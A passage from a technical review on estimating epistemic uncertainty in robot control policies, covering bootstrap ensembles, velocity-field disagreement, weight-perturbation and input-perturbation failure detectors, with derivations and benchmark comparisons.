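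Jain and Bates start with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a result would change with different data. They retrain the model many times, each time giving the training examples new random weights. They prove that the mutual information computed from these retrained models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true probabilities and that enough data would identify it, but they acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

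A retrained network depends on the reweighted dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ and on the random seed $s$, so the bootstrap estimate splits into two parts. With $p_{\mathcal{D}',s}$ for the network's predicted probabilities,

$$I_{\text{boot}} = \underbrace{H\!\left[\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}',s}\,p_{\mathcal{D}',s}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}H\!\left[\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p_{\mathcal{D}',s}\right]}_{\text{from the data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\!\left[H\!\left[\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p_{\mathcal{D}',s}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s}H\!\left[p_{\mathcal{D}',s}\right]\right]}_{\text{from training randomness}}$$

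A deep ensemble keeps the dataset fixed and varies only the seed, so its estimate corresponds to the second part. In four classification tasks, that estimate was 84% to 98% as large as the second part and ranked test examples in nearly the same order.

The data part, which an ordinary deep ensemble misses, was always smaller than the part due to training randomness. It was 11% as large for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 30% for one trained on ImageNet, 37% for a pretrained language model adapted to sort news articles, and 66% for a skin-lesion classifier on top of pretrained image features. Most VLAs also start from a pretrained model, so they may be more like the last two cases. However, the skin-lesion classifier had only 900 training images, so its high value may be due to scarce data as much as to pretraining.

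These results support using an ensemble to rank observations by uncertainty, but the uncertainty estimates themselves are probably too low. The five policies in ThriftyDAgger come closer to the full bootstrap because each trains on its own random resample of the demonstrations. However, an ordinary resample leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples, which is a significant loss when a human operator has to provide each one. Jain and Bates instead gave every example a random positive weight, so each network still trained on the whole dataset.

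### Why comparing final actions misleads

EnsembleDAgger also assumes that the expert handles each situation in one way, which is false for much of the data that flow-matching policies learn from. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left (action −1) and half on the right (+1), regression policies trained with squared error would all learn the average, 0, and drive into the obstacle. The variance across their actions would be close to zero because they would all output nearly the same wrong action.

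Flow-matching policies can represent both routes, but comparing their final actions then causes the opposite error. If two identical policies each choose left or right at random, they differ by 2 half the time, so their average distance is 1. Two policies that have learned different things, one always outputting 0 and the other always outputting +1, also have an average distance of 1. A score based on distance is therefore the same in both cases, although the epistemic uncertainty is 0 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second.

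Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a two-dimensional navigation task where a policy could travel clockwise or anticlockwise around a circle. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher at unfamiliar positions than along either path, but it was also high at the familiar point where the paths divide. Action chunks make this worse because the two routes move further apart with each predicted step. Using only the first few steps discards information. In their simulated manipulation tasks with camera input, the re-noising loss described earlier had an F1 score 42.7% higher on average than that of the variance across five diffusion policies. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct.

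Starting both policies from the same generation noise solves the problem for identical policies, since they then produce identical actions. It works less well for policies that are only similar. In the toy case, noise above 0 leads to +1 and noise below 0 to −1. Suppose a second policy has its boundary at 0.1 instead. It chooses +1 in 46% of cases rather than 50%, a minor difference, but the 4% of noise draws between the two boundaries lead to opposite actions. A score from a single draw is therefore usually zero and occasionally the maximum.

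### Comparing velocity fields

Römer and colleagues compute a score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD) by giving two ensemble members the same partly formed action chunk and comparing the velocities they predict for it, rather than their final actions. Identical members predict identical velocities at every point, whichever route the chunk eventually takes.

The derivation starts from the mutual information $I$ and rewrites it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and large if $p$ often produces actions that $q$ considers very unlikely. With $M$ members whose action distributions are $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the mutual information is approximately the average divergence between each member and the pool of all members:

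$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\right)$$

The pooled distribution is awkward to work with, because it has no velocity field of its own among the trained networks. The KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so Jensen's inequality allows the average over $j$ to move outside:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\right) \le \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

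This upper bound involves only pairs of members, but it can be very loose. With two members, the left side is at most 1 bit, because a single yes-or-no answer identifies which model is right. The right side has no limit, and is infinite if one member always outputs +1 and the other always outputs −1. VFD is therefore better suited to ranking observations than to measuring information in bits.

Computing the pairwise divergences from likelihoods would require the expensive divergence of the velocity field. Römer and colleagues prove a theorem that avoids it. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the exact velocity fields of two distributions and both use the straight-line mixing of noise and data introduced earlier, then

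$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{A^\tau\sim p_1^\tau}\!\left[\lVert u_1(A^\tau,\tau,o)-u_2(A^\tau,\tau,o)\rVert^2\right]d\tau$$

where $p_1^\tau$ is the distribution of partly formed chunks at flow time $\tau$ under the first member.

The proof follows the divergence as generation proceeds. At $\tau=0$ both members start from the same Gaussian noise, so the divergence is zero, and the final value is the sum of its changes along the way. Velocities move probability around without creating or destroying it. Using that fact and integration by parts, the rate of change is

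$$\frac{d}{d\tau}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1^\tau\,\|\,p_2^\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{p_1^\tau}\!\left[(u_1-u_2)^\top\left(\nabla\log p_1^\tau-\nabla\log p_2^\tau\right)\right]$$

The gradients of the log densities are still unknown. But for a mixture of data and Gaussian noise, Tweedie's formula, a classical result in statistics, relates the gradient at a point $x$ to the average data value that could have produced $x$. The velocity depends on the same average. Eliminating it gives

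$$\nabla\log p^\tau(x) = \frac{\tau\,u(x,\tau)-x}{1-\tau}$$

Subtracting one member's expression from the other's cancels $x$, so their gradients differ by $\tau/(1-\tau)$ times the difference in their velocities. Substituting this into the rate of change gives the squared velocity difference with the weight in the theorem.

In practice, each member $i$ generates a chunk in $N$ Euler steps. At each step the other members also predict a velocity for member $i$'s current chunk, $A_i^{\tau_\ell}$. With $\tau_\ell=\ell/N$, the score for an observation $o$ is

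$$\mathrm{VFD}(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\;\mathbb{E}_{A^0}\!\left[\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{\tau_\ell}{1-\tau_\ell}\left\lVert v_i(A_i^{\tau_\ell},\tau_\ell,o)-v_j(A_i^{\tau_\ell},\tau_\ell,o)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

A small batch of noise samples approximates the expectation. The theorem holds for exact velocity fields, but a trained network only approximates one, so the theorem's guarantee does not fully extend to the score.

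Römer and colleagues tested VFD on a two-dimensional problem where every input had two clusters of correct outputs. They trained five models on 4,000 inputs drawn from a ring. VFD was high for inputs far from the ring, and its pattern closely matched that of the actual KL divergence between the learned and true distributions. Having two clusters of correct outputs did not by itself make VFD high.

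### A worked example and the effect of the last step

Two Gaussians provide a simple test of the theorem. Let one member's actions have mean 0 and variance 1, and the other's mean $d$ and variance 1. The velocity difference is the same at every point $x$ and has size

$$\frac{d\,(1-\tau)}{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}$$

Squaring this and applying the weight gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = d^2\int_0^1\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\left(\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2\right)^2}\,d\tau = \frac{d^2}{2}$$

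which is the known KL divergence between these Gaussians. Replacing the integral with ten Euler steps gives $0.498\,d^2$, so the approximation is very accurate here.

The number of steps matters more when policies are sure of their actions. With ten steps, the weight $\tau/(1-\tau)$ rises from 0 at the first step to 4 at the ninth and 9 at the tenth. If the squared velocity difference were constant, the last step would contribute 47% of the score. In the Gaussian example it contributes less than 3%, because the velocities become more similar towards the end. But if two members each always output one fixed action, and these actions are a distance $d$ apart, the velocity difference grows as $d/(1-\tau)$ and the last step contributes 86%. The exact divergence is then infinite, and the score is finite only because the steps stop short of $\tau=1$. Using 20 steps instead of ten would more than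 quadruple the score, so an alarm threshold set with one number of steps is not valid for another.

The emphasis on late steps seems to help detect failures. Römer and colleagues found that leaving out late flow times lowered accuracy more than leaving out early ones. For an ensemble of four, using only $\tau=0.8$ was as accurate as using 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Early in generation the chunk is mostly noise, so the members mainly have to predict how to remove it. Later, the remaining differences between their predictions concern the action itself.

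### Detecting failures

Römer and colleagues tested VFD as a failure score in three environments. In each, the ensemble was the policy controlling the robot and one other trained copy. To save time, they compared velocities only along the controlling policy's generation path, at four flow times and for eight noise samples.

The first environment was Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task. The policies, trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations, succeeded in only 20% of rollouts, although the test situations resembled the training data. The second was LIBERO-Plus, which modifies LIBERO's tasks. SmolVLA succeeded in 49% of 1,800 rollouts with changes to the camera position, the robot's starting pose, sensor noise, the background, the lighting or the object layout. In the third, SmolVLA controlled a real Franka arm that had to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls or place a Lego brick in a drawer.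 The researchers added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background, and the robot succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts.

For every method, the researchers took the highest score from each of 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task, recorded without the changes, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. They compared VFD with ACE, the entropy of the sampled actions, and with STAC, the change in the sampled actions from one query to the next. They also included two novelty detectors, logpZO and RND-OE, which measure how unusual an observation is. logpZO trains a separate flow model on the policy's internal representations of its observations, runs that model backwards, and treats an observation as unusual if it maps to unusually large noise. RND-OE trains a network to copy the output of a fixed random network on the training observations, and the trained network's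 error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations.

| Balanced accuracy | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| RND-OE | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ACE | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| STAC | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

VFD's average is 8 points above the best alternative, logpZO, mainly because VFD raises fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. On LIBERO-Plus, the novelty detectors caught 99% of failures but also raised an alarm in nearly two thirds of successes. A new background or different lighting makes an image unusual even if the policy can still do the task. Such changes don't trigger VFD as long as both members predict the same motion.

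VFD missed more failures than the novelty detectors did. Averaged over the three environments, it detected 63% of failures, compared with 71% for RND-OE. It did worst on Push-T, where it detected 38%. On LIBERO-Plus, it also raised false alarms in about a third of successful rollouts, whereas its 90th-percentile threshold would have given about 10% if conditions had stayed the same.

The advantage over sampling a single policy is also uneven. On LIBERO-Plus, ACE was only 4 points behind VFD and slightly ahead under camera changes, at 0.73 against 0.72. But on the real robot, ACE detected only 22% of failures, while VFD detected 60%. The sampled actions apparently varied little during the robot's failures, and a score from one network tends to miss failures of that kind.

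Results on the real robot also differed by task. VFD had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 for placing the bowl and 0.81 for stacking, the best of the five methods on both tasks. For the drawer task it had 0.60, behind logpZO at 0.71 and RND-OE at 0.67, because it detected only 30% of the failures. That task begins with pulling a Lego brick off a plate. VFD may have missed failures there because a small error in the grasp is enough to cause one, even when the two members' velocities are nearly the same.

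VFD's alarms also tend to come later. On the real robot, its first alarm in a detected failure came on average at 51% of the longest rollout's length, compared with 14% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues therefore also report a version of balanced accuracy in which a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. By this measure, VFD averages 0.60 and logpZO 0.59, but on the real robot logpZO scores 0.64 and VFD 0.58. Some of the novelty detectors' early alarms occur because they tend to flag almost any changed scene, which also causes their false alarms. Still, a user who mainly wants to stop the robot early would have less reason to prefer VFD than the headline figure suggests.

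### What a second copy costs

Each additional member has to process the camera images and the instruction separately, which took about 25 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 5090. Each velocity comparison with eight noise samples added about 14 milliseconds. SmolVLA without monitoring needed 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk. The table shows how computing time and accuracy on the real robot changed with the size of the ensemble and the number of comparisons.

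| Members | Flow times | Noise samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19× |

VFD provides most of its benefit with little extra computation. With one noise sample and one flow time, it needs only one additional velocity prediction and is 3 points less accurate than with the default settings. The policy executes 15 actions per query at 15 actions per second, so it has about a second between queries, which is enough time to run even four ensemble members. A robot that replans several times per second would have less time.

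A second ensemble member also requires more training and memory. Fine-tuning a second copy of SmolVLA for 4,000 steps took about 30 minutes on an RTX 4090, but SmolVLA has only 550 million parameters. A second copy of a 6-billion-parameter policy, like the largest one in the study, takes up much more memory, which an onboard computer may not have. Römer and colleagues also tried using a randomly perturbed copy of the same weights as the second member, which requires no additional training.

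### Blind spots from a shared base

Training several large robot policies from scratch would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model several times on the same data in different random orders. The resulting members differ less than those of an ordinary deep ensemble, which also start from different random weights. If the pretrained model represents two objects in almost the same way, every member inherits this flaw. They may then all reach for the wrong object with similar velocities, which produces a low VFD score.

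There is evidence that the members come to differ from each other. VFD from two members was almost as good as VFD from larger ensembles at predicting which tasks SmolVLA would fail, and it rose when the researchers reworded the instructions. On the real robot, going from two members to four raised balanced accuracy by 5 points, so additional copies from the same base still provided new information. The copies may still share errors, which adding more copies would not reveal.

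The failure-detection experiment also leaves out a case where shared errors seem especially plausible. LIBERO-Plus includes reworded instructions, which reduced SmolVLA's success rate to 6%. Römer and colleagues excluded them because there were too few successes for a balanced test. If a policy's tendency to ignore the instruction and repeat a memorised movement comes from the base model or the shared fine-tuning data, all ensemble members are likely to have it.

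The bootstrap would not solve this either. In Jain and Bates's skin-lesion experiment, every classifier used the same pretrained image features, so neither reweighting the data nor changing the seed could reveal uncertainty about those features. Training each robot policy on differently weighted demonstrations could recover some of the uncertainty that comes from the fine-tuning data. Revealing uncertainty about the base model would require ensemble members with different pretraining.

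## Can perturbing one model's weights replace an ensemble?

Training several copies of a large policy takes time and memory. Randomly changing the weights of one trained policy also produces several models, and takes less of both. If the perturbed copies output similar actions on familiar observations and different actions on unfamiliar ones, a monitor could use them like an ensemble. Unlike ensemble members, however, the copies are not trained after their weights are changed, so they may no longer fit the demonstrations.

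### Dropout and noise in earlier networks

Monte Carlo dropout is a well-established method of this kind. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so each pass uses a different part of the network. The variance of the outputs over repeated passes on the same input serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

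*Introspective Visuomotor Control* (2021) describes an early use of dropout to estimate uncertainty in robot manipulation. The researchers trained a policy with dropout and measured its uncertainty from repeated passes. A second network learned to predict how uncertain the policy would be after a given movement of the robot's hand, so the robot could compare movements without trying them. When failure was likely, the robot moved back to a configuration where the policy's uncertainty was low.

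This approach requires a network trained with dropout, but many large language models are trained without it, as Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*. They instead added noise to an existing model. Their main example was Llama-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 maths word problems in the GSM8K test set. For each of ten answers to a problem, they added random values between 0 and 0.07 to the activations in the feed-forward blocks of layers 20 to 32, which has nearly the same effect as changing the blocks' bias weights. They used the same values in all these layers because independent noise could cancel out.

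The entropy of the ten final answers then served as a score for predicting whether the most common answer was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.716 with ordinary word sampling and 0.761 with the noise added, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 24%. Entropy from word sampling alone and entropy from noise alone correlated at only 0.58, so the noise added some new information. Liu and colleagues call the procedure a kind of "sensitivity analysis", in which stable answers count as evidence that the answer is correct.

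### Low-rank noise in a robot policy

Lee and Har applied weight noise to VLAs in a method called perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, variant $k$ of the policy uses

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\left(B^{(k)}\right)^{\top}$$

Here $A^{(k)}$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, $B^{(k)}$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and all entries are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The strength of the noise is $\sigma$. The product has rank at most $r$, and Lee and Har set $r$ to 64. Drawing and storing the noise this way takes little compute and memory. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the two factors need about 262,000 random numbers, while separate noise for every weight would need 4.2 million.

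The noise is added to the output matrix of the feed-forward block in every transformer layer except the first. These layers are in the vision-language backbone of π_0.5, which uses flow matching, and in the two vision encoders of OpenVLA-OFT, which has a regression head. In both policies, the noise therefore changes how the network represents the scene but leaves the weights of the part that produces the actions unchanged.

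PFD draws the factors $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ once per episode, so each variant remains the same model throughout. If PFD redrew them at every query, the score would change even when the scene did not. For π_0.5, all variants start from the same generation noise, so any difference between their action chunks comes from the weights.

The default is $K=5$ variants, made up of the original policy and four perturbed copies. The robot executes only the original policy's actions. For chunks of $H$ actions with $d$ numbers each, the score at query $t$ is the variance across variants, averaged over the chunk:

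$$u_t = \frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_k\!\left[a^{(k)}_{t+h,i}\right], \qquad U_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=0}^{4}u_{t-j}$$

The failure score $U_t$ averages the last five values of $u_t$, so a brief disagreement has less influence. A rollout's overall score is its highest $U_t$.

PFD compares final actions, so the variance can be large even when the variants' action distributions are almost the same. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) avoids this weakness.

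### Results on LIBERO-PRO

Lee and Har tested PFD with π_0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. This benchmark makes three variants of each of four LIBERO suites by moving the objects, altering the surrounding scene, or changing the objects' colour, texture or size. The test covered 6,000 rollouts across the resulting 12 suites. The closest baseline, called sampling, computes the same variance from five chunks that π_0.5 generates with unchanged weights but different generation noise. ACE, the entropy of sampled hand positions, uses the same five chunks. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

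| Change | Suite | Policy's success rate | Sampling | ACE | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | Spatial | 43.8% | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.961 |
| | Object | 21.0% | 0.484 | 0.425 | 0.640 |
| | Goal | 32.8% | 0.848 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 11.0% | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.852 |
| Surrounding scene | Spatial | 42.2% | 0.794 | 0.888 | 0.823 |
| | Object | 75.8% | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.803 |
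| | Goal | 51.6% | 0.736 | 0.906 | 0.874 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 70.8% | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.872 |
| Object appearance | Spatial | 97.8% | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| | Object | 93.6% | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.958 |
| | Goal | 84.8% | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.892 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 66.6% | 0.849 | 0.914 | 0.878 |

PFD had the highest average AUROC at 0.866, followed by ACE at 0.843 and sampling at 0.814. Two novelty detectors did worse, with random network distillation (the method behind RND-OE) averaging 0.736 and a score based on distance from clusters of familiar representations averaging 0.625.

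PFD beat sampling on all 12 suites. This is good evidence for varying the weights, because both scores use the same formula and the same number of chunks. Larger samples did not close the gap. Sampling averaged 0.806 with two chunks and 0.814 with five, while PFD reached 0.852 with a single perturbed copy. However, each perturbed copy must process the images and the instruction again, whereas sampling can process them once and repeat only the action generation.

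The comparison with ACE is less favourable to PFD, which lost to ACE on six suites, including all three versions of LIBERO-10. Most of PFD's lead in the average comes from the Object suite with moved objects, where ACE fell below chance and PFD reached only 0.640. Without that suite, the averages would be about 0.886 for PFD and 0.880 for ACE. How a score summarises the chunks seems to matter about as much as whether they come from one set of weights or several. Computing ACE's entropy on the perturbed variants' actions would help separate the two effects.

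Lee and Har also set an alarm threshold for each suite from 50 successful rollouts on the unmodified tasks. PFD's balanced accuracy averaged 0.760, compared with 0.712 for sampling and 0.706 for ACE. In the failures it detected, PFD raised its first alarm 56% of the way through the rollout on average, later than sampling at 49%. These times are only roughly comparable, because each average leaves out suites where the method missed most failures or raised too many false alarms.

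In one of the failures PFD detected, the robot repeated a memorised movement. The policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been in the demonstrations, although the plate had moved. PFD's score crossed the threshold before the mistake.

The AUROC values may be too high because, as with token entropy, a rollout's maximum score may partly reflect its length. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that a similar activation-noise score performed close to chance early in rollouts once they controlled for length. All the methods in the table use the same kind of maximum, so their ranking is probably more reliable than the values. Some suites also contain few failures, with a success rate of 97.8% leaving about 11 in 500 rollouts.

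### The real robot and the strength of the noise

For the real-robot test, Lee and Har fine-tuned π_0.5 on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box. They then replaced the cup with a black one and recorded 30 successful and 20 failed rollouts.

| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | First alarm (share of rollout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60% |
| PFD | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51% |
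| Cluster distance | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51% |
| Sampling | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48% |
| ACE | 0.716 | 0.725 | 33% |

Random network distillation did best. Lee and Har suggest that an unusual image is a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task in a fixed workspace. PFD came second, but its lead over sampling is uncertain because an AUROC near 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 20 failures and 30 successes. The difference in balanced accuracy equals one more detected failure.

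Before the test, Lee and Har had to choose the noise strength $\sigma$. If it is too small, all the perturbed copies return nearly the same action, and if it is too large, they stop working even in familiar scenes. Lee and Har tried a range of strengths in three settings, using one perturbed copy each time.

| Policy and setting | Range with stable AUROC | Best strength | AUROC at best strength |
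|---|---|---|---|
| π_0.5, unmodified LIBERO-10 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.892 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, unmodified LIBERO-10 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.958 |
| π_0.5, real robot with green cup | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.750 |

The OpenVLA-OFT result shows that weight noise can give a regression head a useful failure score, which sampling cannot do. But this result is the best value from a sweep on familiar tasks, so it provides little evidence about performance under distribution shift.

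Different models can be expected to need different strengths, because $\sigma$ is not set relative to the size of the trained weights and the noise goes into different layers. It is more worrying that the best strength differs by a factor of six between the two π_0.5 settings, which have the same architecture and perturbed layers. On the real robot, AUROC fell to 0.655 at a strength of 0.2 and to 0.40 at 0.3, so using 0.6, the best strength in simulation, would probably have made the monitor useless.

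Choosing the strength by AUROC also requires labelled failures. Lee and Har describe PFD as training-free, and no network needs further training, but on the real robot they used 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup to choose $\sigma$. With so few failures, they could rule out a very poor setting but not distinguish between good ones. The standard error is about 0.1, so the AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.75 at strengths between 0.05 and 0.15 are effectively equal, and an AUROC of 0.40 is compatible with chance.

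The requirement was less of a burden in simulation, where Lee and Har chose a noise strength of 0.6 on the unmodified LIBERO-10 tasks and kept it for all 12 modified suites. One value therefore worked across many changes for the same trained policy. A rule that uses only successful demonstrations might avoid the need for failures. For example, it could choose the strongest noise at which the perturbed copies still reproduce the demonstrated actions, but researchers would have to test whether that strength also detects failures well.

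### Random noise is not a posterior

Lee and Har motivate PFD with the Bayesian decomposition of variance, in which the variants would be samples from the posterior over weights. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, analyse when this assumption is justified for classifiers. They use the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior approaches a narrow Gaussian around the best weights given enough data. Adding small Gaussian noise to the trained weights can then approximate sampling from the posterior.

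For a finite dataset, the theorem's error bound becomes small only if the number of training examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. A policy with 3 billion weights would need far more than $9\times10^{18}$ examples. OpenVLA's training set, one of the larger ones, has 970,000 episodes. With unlimited data, the posterior shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty disappears. The theorem therefore gives the least support when data is scarce, which is when a monitor especially needs a reliable uncertainty estimate.

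The bound also depends on the shape of the noise. PFD's noise has the same average size in every direction within a weight matrix, while a posterior is narrow in directions that the data determine and wide in others. Suppose a policy has two weights, $a = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, each with a prior variance of 1. All 100 demonstrations are at the observation $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 0)$, where the demonstrated action has variance 1. The demonstrations determine $\theta_1$ quite precisely but contain no information about $\theta_2$.

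| Observation | Action variance under the posterior | Action variance under equal noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar: (0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 |

The posterior gives the unfamiliar observation 100 times the variance of the familiar one. Adding noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the two weights gives the unfamiliar observation a quarter of the familiar one's variance, because the resulting variance, $\sigma^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, depends on the size of the observation and not on the demonstrations.

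In a deep network, training does affect the result, but only through the weights it produces. The entries of PFD's noise matrix are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2 r/d_{\text{in}}$. For weak noise, the variance of an action $a$ across perturbed copies is therefore approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) \approx \sum_{W}\frac{\sigma^2 r}{d_{\text{in}}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial a}{\partial W}\right\rVert_F^2$$

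where the sum covers all perturbed matrices and the norm adds up the squared derivatives with respect to every weight. This is a measure of local sensitivity. It is high wherever small weight changes have a large effect on the action, including in well-practised movements that require precision.

Sensitivity could still be related to missing data. Lee and Har expect models with similar weights to produce similar actions where the demonstrations constrain the policy well. Training may encourage this, since gradient descent with random batches tends to find weights whose neighbours also fit the training data. It would not encourage the same agreement on unfamiliar observations.

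Wang and Ji's experiments give mixed support. They used weight noise to distinguish a classifier's usual images from images of another dataset. On six of the eight pairs of datasets, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98. On the other two, which used a classifier trained on the 100 object categories of CIFAR-100, it was 0.51 against street-view house numbers and 0.39 against scene photographs. Using the entropy of the unperturbed classifier's output instead gave an AUROC within 0.03 of weight noise's on all eight pairs, so the noise added little. PFD's consistent lead over sampling is more encouraging than these results.

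Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, warn that networks with different weights often represent similar functions, and that their disagreement can follow aleatoric noise more closely than a lack of data. This concern also applies to ensembles and dropout. The paper adds that some decisions need only a correct ranking, so a score can be useful even if it underestimates the uncertainty. A failure monitor that sets its threshold from successful rollouts makes this kind of decision. PFD's results support using it to rank rollouts by their risk of failure, but not treating its variance as an estimate of the epistemic term.

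### A perturbed copy against a trained one

Lee and Har did not compare PFD with a trained ensemble. The most direct comparison comes from Römer and colleagues, who replaced the second ensemble member in VFD with a perturbed copy of SmolVLA. They added Gaussian noise to each weight tensor, with a standard deviation proportional to the tensor's own. They drew this noise once and kept it for all rollouts, including those used to set the threshold. They computed the score by comparing the two models' velocities at one flow time for one noise sample.

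On the 152 real-robot rollouts from the earlier VFD experiment, the perturbed copy had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 70% for a separately trained second ensemble member using the same number of velocity comparisons. The standard deviations across three sets of calibration rollouts were 1 and 2 points, so the difference is small. The perturbed copy's balanced accuracy was 14 points higher than ACE's and 25 points higher than STAC's. Neither of those methods needs a second model.

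At this minimal budget, a perturbed copy performed almost as well as a trained one. But trained ensembles improved with more computation, reaching 78% with four members. It is unclear whether several perturbed copies would improve as much. PFD's average AUROC rose only from 0.852 with one perturbed copy to 0.866 with four, although it used a different score and policy.

A perturbed copy saves training time but hardly any computing time on the robot. It added 29 milliseconds per query, versus 32 for the trained member, because its backbone also has to process the images and the instruction. Perturbing only the action expert avoids this step and makes each query just 8% slower than the policy alone, but balanced accuracy then reached 62% at most. Much of the useful disagreement therefore seems to come from how the backbone represents the scene, which is also where PFD adds its noise to π_0.5.

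Balanced accuracy also depended on the noise strength here. It was between 66% and 68% when the noise was 10% to 20% of the weights' standard deviation in the backbone and 5% to 20% in the action expert, but fell below 46% at 50% in the backbone. Römer and colleagues chose the strengths from a grid of eight values for each part, apparently using the same rollouts, so 68% may be slightly optimistic. A large error is unlikely because accuracy varied little across those ranges. Measuring noise relative to the existing weights could make a setting easier to transfer than PFD's $\sigma$, although they tested only one policy on the real robot.

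### Changing the input instead

A monitor can also make small changes to the policy's input instead of its weights. Wang and Ji show that, under certain conditions, a small change to the weights has the same effect on the output as some small change to the input. The reverse holds in a first layer that multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Adding $\delta$ to the input has the same effect as adding $W\delta x^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the weights, since multiplying the added matrix by $x$ gives $W\delta$. But the matching weight change depends on $x$, so one fixed weight perturbation corresponds to a different input change in every scene.

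Li and colleagues define an input-perturbation score using paraphrased instructions. They query the policy with $K$ versions of the instruction and average the distance between each pair of resulting chunks:

$$u_t = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}d\!\left(A_t^{(i)},A_t^{(j)}\right)$$

The distance $d$ is the average gap between corresponding actions in the two chunks, after rescaling each action dimension. The same formula works for altered images, which were made with slightly shifted crops and mild changes in colour and brightness. Both scores work with regression heads, because changing the input can change even a deterministic output.

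For OpenVLA-OFT in a version of LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug in the scene, the median disagreement was 0.078 for altered images, 0.019 for paraphrases and 0.009 for noise in the hidden activations. All three were higher in failed rollouts than in successful ones. The altered images caused the most disagreement because they changed the policy's actions most, but this doesn't mean they predict failure best.

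Disagreement between paraphrases can reflect a lack of training data, but mainly data about language. The original OpenVLA was fine-tuned on a single wording for each LIBERO task. On LIBERO-Spatial, replacing that wording with a paraphrase reduced its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. Further training on paraphrased instructions eliminated this drop, which fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can reduce. However, disagreement between paraphrases is a poor indicator of whether the robot has seen a particular cup before.

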